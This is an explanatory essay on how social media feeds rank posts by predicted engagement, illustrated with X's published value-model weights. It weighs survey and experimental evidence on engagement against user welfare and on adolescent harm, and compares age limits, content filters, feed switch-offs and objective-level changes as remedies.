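# Age limits on social media and the ranking objectives they leave in place

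## How a feed decides what to show

A social media feed is the list of posts, videos and advertisements that a user sees on opening an app such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. Early feeds mostly showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The large platforms now use recommender systems instead, software that picks a few dozen items for each user from everything recently posted and puts them in order. Several governments hold these feeds responsible for harm to children and have passed laws to limit it, many through age limits. How far these laws reach depends on how the software chooses items.

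Companies publish little about how their feeds choose what to show. The main exception is X (Twitter until July 2023), which released part of its code in March 2023 and much more in 2026, so the specifics below come largely from X. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who examined the first release for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, called it "a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use". The general design therefore applies to other feeds, though the specific numbers do not.

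### Candidates and predictions

No system could score every post for every user. Twitter said in 2023 that people posted roughly 500 million tweets a day, and each time a user opened the feed, a first stage selected about 1,500 of them as candidates. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user didn't follow. The system found the second half partly through the likes and replies of people the user followed or people with similar interests. It also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place users and posts in one space, where closer points indicate more similar interests.

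The design that X (2026) described in May 2026 keeps both streams. A user's history of likes, replies and shares goes into the embedding, so past behaviour shapes the pool before any ranking starts. The system then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Facebook (2021) explained this step with an imaginary user, Juan, who often interacts with his friend Saanvi and has engaged more with videos than with photos. Saanvi's new running video ranks above another friend's photo of a cocker spaniel because the model predicts that Juan is more likely to like the video.

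Engineers train the predictor on records of what users did with earlier posts. Twitter's 2023 model was a neural network with about 48 million parameters, trained continuously on such records, that produced ten probabilities per tweet. X has since replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. X lists fifteen actions that this model predicts, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering on a post and following its author. Four of the fifteen signal displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

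The model scores each candidate post separately, using the user's history and the post itself. X says it does this so that scores stay consistent and can be stored for reuse. Separate scoring also means that this stage doesn't account for what else will appear in the same feed.

### The value model

Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. Someone has to decide how much a likely reply counts against a likely "like", and the company settles this in a formula, the value model, which gives each post a single score:

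score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The company chooses the weights, giving positive ones to actions it wants more of and negative ones to actions such as reporting a post.

As an invented example, suppose a feed predicts only likes and replies and has to rank two posts for one user. Post A, a cousin's holiday photo, has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. Post B, a stranger's sneer at a politician, has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply. The company gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

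- Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.30
- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.45

The sneer goes on top. Now the company lowers the reply weight from 10 to 2 and touches nothing else.

- Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.22
- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.04) = 0.13

The photo now ranks first, although the user, the posts and the predictions are the same as before. The predictions may have been perfectly accurate both times. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 5, so the company decides which one ranks higher by setting the weight above or below that figure.

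Sorting by score is nearly the last step, but X makes several adjustments around it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, describes them. A second post from the same account keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third about 44 per cent, down to a floor of 25 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. One little-seen post from a small account may move up to around fifteenth place. Another step spreads out similar posts. The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35, because final checks for spam, gore and other barred material will remove some.

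### The weights X has published

Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the 2023 release and noted that no major platform had published one before. It was missing from the code itself because Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored them separately. Twitter had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote, which probably explains why accounts of the 2023 weights disagree. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relying on a reading from the day of the release, reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a later analysis of the code, gives 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide by Tweet Hunter, a company that sells tools to X users, lists most of the other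 weights.

X's May 2026 description gave the formula without its weights. The weights followed in a release on 13 August, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) goes through them one by one. Some of the weights from the two periods compare as follows.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | not in the formula | 4 |
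| Share by copying the link | not in the formula | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74, one term shared with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | as above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of people who have already liked or reported it. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation to the code the next day. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. The large negative weight makes even an unlikely report affect the score, but the net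 effect is still positive.

For the same reason, the fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 does not show that replies now matter less on X. The predictor and the other terms in the sum have also changed. The weights are also not enough to tell how far a post will spread. Narayanan made this point about Twitter's boost for paying subscribers, which multiplied their scores by two to four. The effect on their audience could be smaller or larger, depending on how users respond and how the system then learns from the responses.

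A notable difference between the two formulas is how they treat viewing time. Narayanan was pleased to find that Twitter in 2023 apparently made no use of dwell, the time a user pauses on a post while scrolling. He argued that people slow down for things they would never choose to share, and that a feed optimized for pauses will fill up with them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 weights include 0.004 for every predicted second of viewing. That is a small weight (125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty), but it means X ranks posts partly by how long it expects users to view them.

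X has also adjusted a single weight to change what its feed favours. In August 2026 researchers reported that the feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' stated values. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the finding was out of date. He said X had known that predicted replies were the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that draw responses by making people angry, and had therefore raised the weight on replies to friends' posts the month before. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes 20, or four times the usual weight.

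On that reading, the change would reorder the two invented posts. With X's ordinary weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, and ignoring the later adjustments, the cousin's photo scores 0.15 and the stranger's sneer scores 0.225. If the user and the cousin follow each other, the photo's score rises to 0.30 and it ranks first. The sneer's score does not fall, and a furious quarrel between friends would get the same increase as the photo. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed.

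This description assumes that X's publications are accurate. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's statement that outside researchers independently trained and ran the scoring system before the August release. That is good evidence that the code works, but it does not establish that the live service uses the same weights today.

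### Objective, predictor, rules and interface

Engagement, in all these documents, means recorded behaviour: clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. A feed's ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build its ranking system to increase. On X, that quantity is mostly a weighted sum of predicted engagement, which includes negatively weighted actions such as tapping "not interested". All fifteen actions X listed in May are things a person does inside the app, and none is a considered answer to whether the time there was well spent. The next section examines the evidence on how far engagement differs from people's considered judgements of their time in the app.

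The objective is distinct from three other things that people often have in mind when they complain about "the algorithm". The first is the predictor, which engineers judge by its accuracy. A more accurate predictor produces a feed that follows the objective more closely, whatever the objective is. If the weights favour quarrels, for example, a more accurate predictor will be better at finding them.

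Content rules are separate from ranking. X runs a visibility system alongside its ranking that can let a post through, put it behind a warning or drop it. This system applies stricter tests to posts from accounts the user does not follow. A rule against gore removes gory posts however high they score, but the remaining posts keep the order that the value model gave them.

The interface also affects how long someone stays. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, endless scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom, and notifications prompt people to return to an app they have closed. A legislator could ban all of these features without changing any of the weights in the feed. But the interface and the ranking are not fully separate. When videos start by themselves, watch time reflects inertia as well as choice, and the predictor learns from both. Notifications can also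 have their own ranking system. X's older public code, for example, contains a separate notification service with its own model for predicting engagement.

Advertising is much of the reason companies rank feeds to increase users' time and activity. Most large feeds are free to use and earn money from advertisements. Someone who scrolls for forty minutes sees more of them than someone who scrolls for ten, and every like or pause adds to the record the company uses to match advertisements to people. The link to ranking is indirect, since none of X's fifteen predictions concerns revenue, and in 2023 Twitter added advertisements only after it had ranked the tweets. But a change of weights that made users more content and shortened their visits would reduce revenue immediately, while any gain from their staying loyal for years would come later and be much harder to measure.

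Governments have mostly responded with rules for children. Australia set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on the main platforms. The United Kingdom's children's codes require services to filter harmful material out of children's feeds, and US states have passed account limits, age checks and restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. If ranking for engagement serves people badly, do these measures correct that failure or only reduce the number of people exposed to it?

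## When engagement departs from what users want

A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement is using something it can measure as a proxy for something it cannot. Companies do this, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, because a goal such as keeping people entertained doesn't help them decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, while predicted clicks and viewing time do. The usual justification is what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want and that their choices therefore show what they want.

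Some posts attract a lot of engagement from users who, on reflection, would rather have seen something else. A system built to maximize engagement will show those posts anyway. A remedy for engagement ranking would have to correct this failure, which does not depend on the user's age.

### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement can depart from what users want even on a platform whose only aim is to make them happy. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, taking the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment. The host would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

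In their model each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the time against other uses of it, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user meets a stream of items, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
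- W is the value of what the user could have done in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user takes the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first system 2 is still getting something from the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net gain of v − W per item. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and gives up something else. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

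session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, system 2 does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

A higher p lengthens the session and lowers welfare. Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, and the company tries increasingly moreish content that is otherwise no better.

| p | Items the user wanted | Items beyond that | Session length | Welfare |
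|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The company records sessions doubling in length while the user's welfare falls from 5 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks where welfare reaches zero. If moreishness rises slightly further, the user goes "cold turkey", and the company loses a customer who had seemed among its most engaged.

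A nine-item session can also result from better content. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q to 8/9, the session again lasts nine items, but welfare is 9 instead of 1. The company cannot distinguish these cases by session length alone.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable. Suppose that v in the example rises with p, from 2 to 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, drops to 4.2 at 0.8 and reaches zero just below 0.9, while engagement keeps rising. Engagement can also rise as welfare falls without any impulse. With p at 0, stretching content out so that q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.3 doubles the session to ten items and cuts welfare from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that whenever the most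 engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or holds interest for longer at a lower value per item. They also prove that engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Engagement and welfare can rise together in other cases too, such as when p stays at 0 and better content raises both q and v.

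The model also shows when keeping a user out would help. At p = 0.8 in the table, welfare is 1, so barring the user would lower her welfare by 1, while reducing p to 0 would raise it by 4. But the model assumes that users correctly judge how a visit will affect them, which is optimistic for adults and more so for thirteen-year-olds. Someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness will keep coming back even when visits make her worse off. At p = 0.9, her sessions last 14 items and her welfare is −4, so a ban would leave her better off.

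The argument so far is about what can happen. The model leaves out habit, in which past use changes what a person later wants, and its numbers don't describe any actual feed. Finding out whether real feeds depart from what users want requires asking those users.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding the page as it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and, for each tweet, asked participants to rate the author's emotions and their own, and to say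 whether the tweet was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The chronological set controls for people's choice of whom to follow. Without it, an angry feed might only mean that someone follows angry accounts. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the chronological ratings varied).

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
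|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

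The last two rows show how well engagement works as a proxy for what users want. Twitter's internal experiments had already established that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If time and clicks tracked what people want on reflection, the ranked tweets should have won easily, but they won by a very small margin overall and lost on politics. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted, and for political tweets it was misleading.

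Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. They scored each person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the ten highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When asked what they want, people may choose a feed that is more comfortable for them but no fairer to their opponents.

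It is unclear how far that drawback would carry over to a real service. The new feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one in a survey is not much like scrolling. Readers could also have misjudged what authors felt, but GPT-4, a language model that rated the same tweets, gave broadly the same results. The audit covers one service over two weeks, shortly after Elon Musk bought it.

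### Likes, replies and values

A newer audit, which set off the argument about "ragebait" in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their own values, using a standard psychological list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security. They then used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values expressed in posts, and compared the posts available from followed accounts with those that X's ranked feed favoured.

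The available posts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was marginally positive.

Epstein and colleagues then looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts went to posts that fitted people's values, whichever party they supported. Replies matched those values much less closely and, among Democrats, went slightly against them, probably because people reply to argue. Both formulas the company has published give a predicted reply at least ten times the weight of a predicted like. If people do reply to argue, some of the failure comes from how a company weights different kinds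 of engagement, and the company could reduce it without giving up engagement data.

The evidence for the explanation is thin. It rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs to be tested in an experiment. Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants to read, since a person can care a great deal about nature and open X for the football. A feed can also go against people's values without favouring their political opponents. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reported that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22 per cent for the far-left users who followed them, though this estimate came from only 51 such participants.

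In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults designed feeds for imagined people and then discussed their choices. They thought platforms keep engagement metrics because the metrics suit the business, regardless of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately left out this business motive. Their result means that removing it would not be enough, because a well-meaning company that still inferred what users want from their behaviour would make the same mistake.

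### A bad proxy is not the same as a health hazard

None of these audits measured anyone's mental health. A feed can show people posts they would rather have skipped without making them more depressed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on wellbeing or on dislike of the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users over six months, also found no effect on wellbeing.

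Harm can also occur when engagement matches what users want. A teenager with an eating disorder may say, after careful thought, that she wants more videos about dieting, and a feed that followed her stated preference would show them to her. A filter that removed those videos might protect her while leaving the rest of her feed ranked by predicted engagement.

### Which harms run through the ranking

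Laws on children's use of social media address many harms, and ranking plausibly contributes to only some of them. A rough test is whether the harm would continue if the feed showed only recent posts from accounts the child chose to follow.

Repeated exposure to self-harm or diet content would mostly shrink, because much of it comes from strangers whose videos the system selected. Pausing on a video can be enough to bring more like it. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, a 19-year-old woman described hesitating over a few Instagram videos that matched her low mood, after which "it just spirals". Researchers have reproduced the pattern with simulated accounts. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) cites tests in which TikTok showed simulated teenage accounts suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8. *When Youth Enter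 the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports that on the Chinese video services Douyin and Kwai, merely viewing the comments on harmful videos raised the number of harmful recommendations by 50 per cent within 24 hours.

Tests with simulated accounts show how a system responds to certain behaviour, but not how many children behave that way, and the results vary between services. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a comparison of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than older accounts. On Douyin and Kwai, age made no such difference, but the supply of harmful videos did matter. A government crackdown in 2025 cut their prevalence by more than 75 per cent.

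Instagram staff warned as early as March 2020 that the app's algorithmic Explore page could send users deep into harmful content, according to The Wall Street Journal. Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes a later internal study, and the figures here come from 段智恆's summary of that report for the financial news site cnyes. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5 per cent of those posts focused on body shape, judged bodies or touched on disordered eating, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others. The posts broke none of Instagram's rules. Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found only a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have looked for such posts themselves.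 A ranking system trained on behaviour would respond to even a brief search by showing more of the same, but the study could not separate the effect of ranking from that of the teenagers' own searches.

Ranking, autoplay and notifications all contribute to compulsive use. The best evidence for the role of ranking comes from a field experiment on a video platform, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), in which a campaign changed at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to each user. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 per cent and night-time use by nearly 15 per cent. Some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks because the recommender system adapted to the change. More night-time viewing is not necessarily compulsive, however. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classed 27 per cent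 of its TikTok users as highly likely to be addicted, but it relied on a questionnaire given to volunteers, and the link it found between addiction scores and heavy use cannot show what caused either.

Bullying in private messages does not depend on ranking. Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* describes how testers used one Instagram Teen Account to send another a message urging the recipient to kill themselves. The message arrived with no filter or warning. No ranking system chose it, so changing the ranking objective would not have stopped it.

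Contact by strangers is mostly of this type too, since it depends on who may message a child or comment on their posts. Ranking can still bring those posts a wider audience. On Douyin and Kwai, 43 per cent of the comments on sexualized videos of teenagers were positive, and many of these were grooming disguised as praise. A different ranking might have brought those videos fewer viewers, but only a rule on comments or messages would stop the remaining viewers from writing to the child.

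### How strong the evidence on adolescents is

Reviews of social media and adolescent mental health mostly find a small association but disagree about whether it matters. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) finds consistent links between social media use and depression, self-injurious thoughts, behavioural problems and substance use. HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026) reports that the review covered 153 studies and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.21. Squaring those correlations shows that variation in social media use is associated with about 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in these outcomes among young people.

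Critics think even this claim is too strong. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2026), one expert called the results weak and probably inflated by flaws in the method, and warned that policymakers might read them as support for restrictions that would not help children. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* summarizes a separate analysis of 46 studies that found no clinically relevant link between time spent and mental health problems. But a review discussed by The Mental Elf found a modest association with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. *Social media use and adolescent mental health*, a review of earlier reviews, calls the findings "inconsistent and contradictory" and raises the possibility that many of the studies were too small to detect an effect.

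Larger samples would not show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, and trouble at home could increase both unhappiness and scrolling. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* states that observational studies in general cannot establish causation, and turns to randomized trials of reduced use instead. Studies of time spent on social media also combine messaging friends with watching recommended videos, so even proof that social media is harmful would not show how much of the harm came from the feed's ranking.

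The small averages don't rule out harm to some teenagers, however. The review that The Mental Elf discusses found relatively few studies of young people with clinical diagnoses, who may be most at risk. In Meta's study, the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies made up 19 per cent of the sample. If ranking harmed only a group like that, the correlation across all adolescents could still be small. To test for such harm, a trial would have to recruit these teenagers deliberately and vary their feeds.

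## Limiting exposure, constraining a feed and changing its objective

A law or a company can restrict who uses a service, remove certain posts from its feed, switch off the personalised ranking, or change what the ranking is designed to increase. Any of these can reduce the number of harmful posts that children see, so a fall in that number is not enough to establish whether anyone has changed how the feed selects posts.

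### Four places to act

An access limit is a rule on who may hold an account or view a service, or for how long. Australia's took effect on 10 December 2025, when many younger teenagers who opened TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram or YouTube found their accounts locked and were told to verify their age (Nash, 2026, *Is an under-16 social media ban the right course?*). *Is banning under 16s from social media protection or exclusion* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that at least ten other countries are pursuing such bans. An access limit does not change the ranking software, so adults, and children who get round the check, keep the feed they had before.

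A ranking constraint removes or demotes certain content and leaves the rest in its old order. The United Kingdom's duty to filter children's feeds is an example. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, give the idea an exact form, using videos that people flag as unwanted. Their method keeps the existing ranker, which might predict watch time, because retraining it is costly. A later step drops every video whose score on a chosen measure falls below a threshold, λ. The aim is then:

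maximise the expected value of the feed, subject to: expected share of unwanted videos ≤ α

Here α is a ceiling that someone sets in advance. To find λ, the method uses records from n users whose flags are known, and picks the lowest threshold for which:

(n × average share of flagged videos + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is a safety margin, equivalent to one more user who flagged everything. With 999 users and a ceiling of 2 per cent, the average share in the records may be at most about 1.9 per cent. The guarantee holds on average, not for each person, and it assumes that future users resemble the recorded ones. The method fills any gaps the filter leaves in the feed with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. "The expected value of the feed" can still mean predicted watch time.

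A feed switch-off replaces the personalised feed with a non-personalised one, such as recent posts from followed accounts. Some US states have passed laws to do this for minors. The feed then stops ranking posts for engagement for those users. If it orders them by recency instead, a cruel post from two minutes ago ranks above a kind one from an hour ago, regardless of which the reader would prefer.

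An objective-level correction changes what the ranking system optimizes for, for the users it still serves. In the value model, the company might cut the weight on replies or add a term that predicts how the user would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time. Not every change of weights is a correction, since raising the weight on watch time would probably make the objective worse.

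### Counting exposures

A simple identity separates the quantities that these remedies change:

harmful exposures = number of users × time per user × harmful items per unit of time

Suppose 1,000 children each spend 1.5 hours a day on a service and meet 2 harmful items an hour.

| Change | Children | Hours a day | Harmful items an hour | Exposures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 3,000 |
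| An age limit removes 40 per cent of the children | 600 | 1.5 | 2 | 1,800 |
| A filter or a new objective halves the hourly rate | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Both | 600 | 1.5 | 1 | 900 |

An age limit lowers the number of users, a daily cap lowers the time each one spends, and a ranking constraint lowers the number of harmful items each one sees per hour. Switching off the feed or changing its objective also acts mainly on this hourly rate, but is likely to change the time spent as well. In Twitter's experiments, people spent less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. If a switch-off cut the rate to 1.5 and the time to 1.2 hours, the total would be 1,800 harmful items, the same as under the age limit. The 600 children who remained under the age limit would still see 2 harmful items an hour.

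The effect of an age limit on total exposure also depends on which children leave. In Meta's internal survey, teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much troubling content about bodies as the others did. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 children meet 6 harmful items an hour and the other 800 meet 1, which again makes 3,000 exposures a day. If the age limit removes 400 children, including all of the 200, 900 exposures remain. If none of the 200 leave, 2,400 remain. The second outcome is a real possibility because a ban is expected to fail with determined teenagers, according to the University of Oxford comment, and heavy users have the most reason to be determined.

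The identity also covers only one service. The same comment warns that a ban will encourage teenagers to find "new, riskier spaces". If each of the 400 excluded children spent an hour a day on a smaller service with 3 harmful items an hour, they would see 1,200 harmful items a day there, which would cancel the whole reduction in exposure. These numbers are invented, but because such a shift is possible, an evaluation has to follow the children who leave as well as the service they left.

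### One child after her sixteenth birthday

If an excluded child has just turned fourteen and would have seen 3 harmful items a day on the service, the age limit spares her about 2,190 of them over two years, provided she stays off and finds no substitute. When she opens an account at sixteen, she starts seeing 3 a day. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls this "a sudden cliff edge at sixteen". Dr Winstone, quoted in Epigram's *Why is banning social media for under 16s wrong*, says that if the recommendation systems stay as they are, "we're just changing the age at which people encounter it".

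Her new account gives the feed no history to rank from, but this protects her very little. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, set up automated TikTok accounts that searched for one topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then watched in full any video on that topic that appeared in the main feed. The chosen topic made up 44.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for cooking and for sports betting, and 38 per cent for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, it made up 8.5 per cent for cooking and 1.5 per cent for each of the other two. A sixteen-year-old who searches for diet videos could therefore see many of them in her feed almost at once.

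Halving the hourly rate would have spared the same girl 1.5 items a day from the age of fourteen. By sixteen it would have spared her about 1,095 items, half as many as the age limit would have. The two totals would be equal by eighteen, and after that the lower rate would have spared her more for as long as she used the service. This comparison counts an exposure at fourteen as no worse than one at seventeen, which defenders of age limits dispute.

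### Three tests

Three questions help to tell an objective-level correction from a remedy that only reduces exposure:

- Does the ranking change for the users who remain?
- Does the protection outlast the age threshold?
- Does the company still gain from the old behaviour?

A full correction needs a yes, a yes and a no.

The question about ranking is whether the formula changes, since the order of posts changes whenever someone likes a video. One way to check is to find out which measurements the company uses to judge a new version. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a live test of a new watch-time predictor on a video service. Its headline measures were of engagement. Videos per session rose from 28.52 to 31.16, and skips within three seconds fell by 6.23 per cent. Total viewing time hardly changed and dislikes fell by 8.34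 per cent, so users may well have preferred the new version. Still, the engineers improved the predictor and judged the result mostly by what people watched. An age limit on that service would give them no reason to judge the next version differently.

The question about the age threshold identifies changes that apply only to children. The question about gain is harder to answer because it concerns what the company will do next. As long as extra minutes bring in money, a company has a reason to adopt the weakest version of a remedy and make up the lost minutes some other way.

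### Five hard cases

The table gives the results for five remedies that are hard to classify. The first three results assume that the rule covers only minors.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | New objective for those who remain? | Outlasts the age threshold? | Does the company still gain from raising engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour daily cap | Time | No | No | Yes, up to the hour |
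| Autoplay ban | Time | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on targeted advertising | Revenue per minute | No | No | Yes, but less |
| "Not interested" button | Hourly rate, for those who press it | No | Yes, with continued use | Yes |
| Separate children's feed with its own objective | Hourly rate | Yes, for children | No | Yes, from everyone else |

Virginia passed a one-hour daily limit for under-16s, which a federal judge blocked in February 2026, according to CNA's *Judge blocks Virginia law restricting social media for children*. If all 1,000 children in the example used the service for exactly 1.5 hours, a one-hour cap would cut exposures to 2,000. If half of them used it for 30 minutes and half for two and a half hours, the same cap would cut exposures to 1,500, because it would limit only the heavy users. The cap would not change how the feed is ranked within the hour. A strict cap does change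 the company's incentive once a child has used up the hour, because a more gripping feed then earns it nothing more that day. The company still gains by bringing back the next day a child who would otherwise have stopped at 20 minutes.

A reminder that users can dismiss has no such effect. TikTok set a default prompt at 60 minutes a day, and in its tests teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). At the example's rate of 2 harmful items an hour, that would spare each child one item every 20 days. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) quotes a project manager who described the tool's purpose as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The documents come from a complaint by a state, which selected them to make its case against TikTok. But the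 usage figures are TikTok's own, and according to the complaint, the company did not return to the problem.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix users in the United States to keep autoplay on or turn it off. Turning it off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day on average and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. People took about 24 seconds longer between programmes, but they came back to Netflix as soon as before. If the daily effect carried over to the 1,000 children, exposures would fall from 3,000 to 2,300. It may not carry over, since the participants were adults and viewers of short videos on TikTok already swipe to reach the next one.

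An autoplay ban does not change the ranking formula, but it removes some of the viewing that happens only because the next video starts automatically. The predictor learns from watch time, so the company then pursues the same objective with a better proxy. This improvement would extend to adults if the ban covered everyone.

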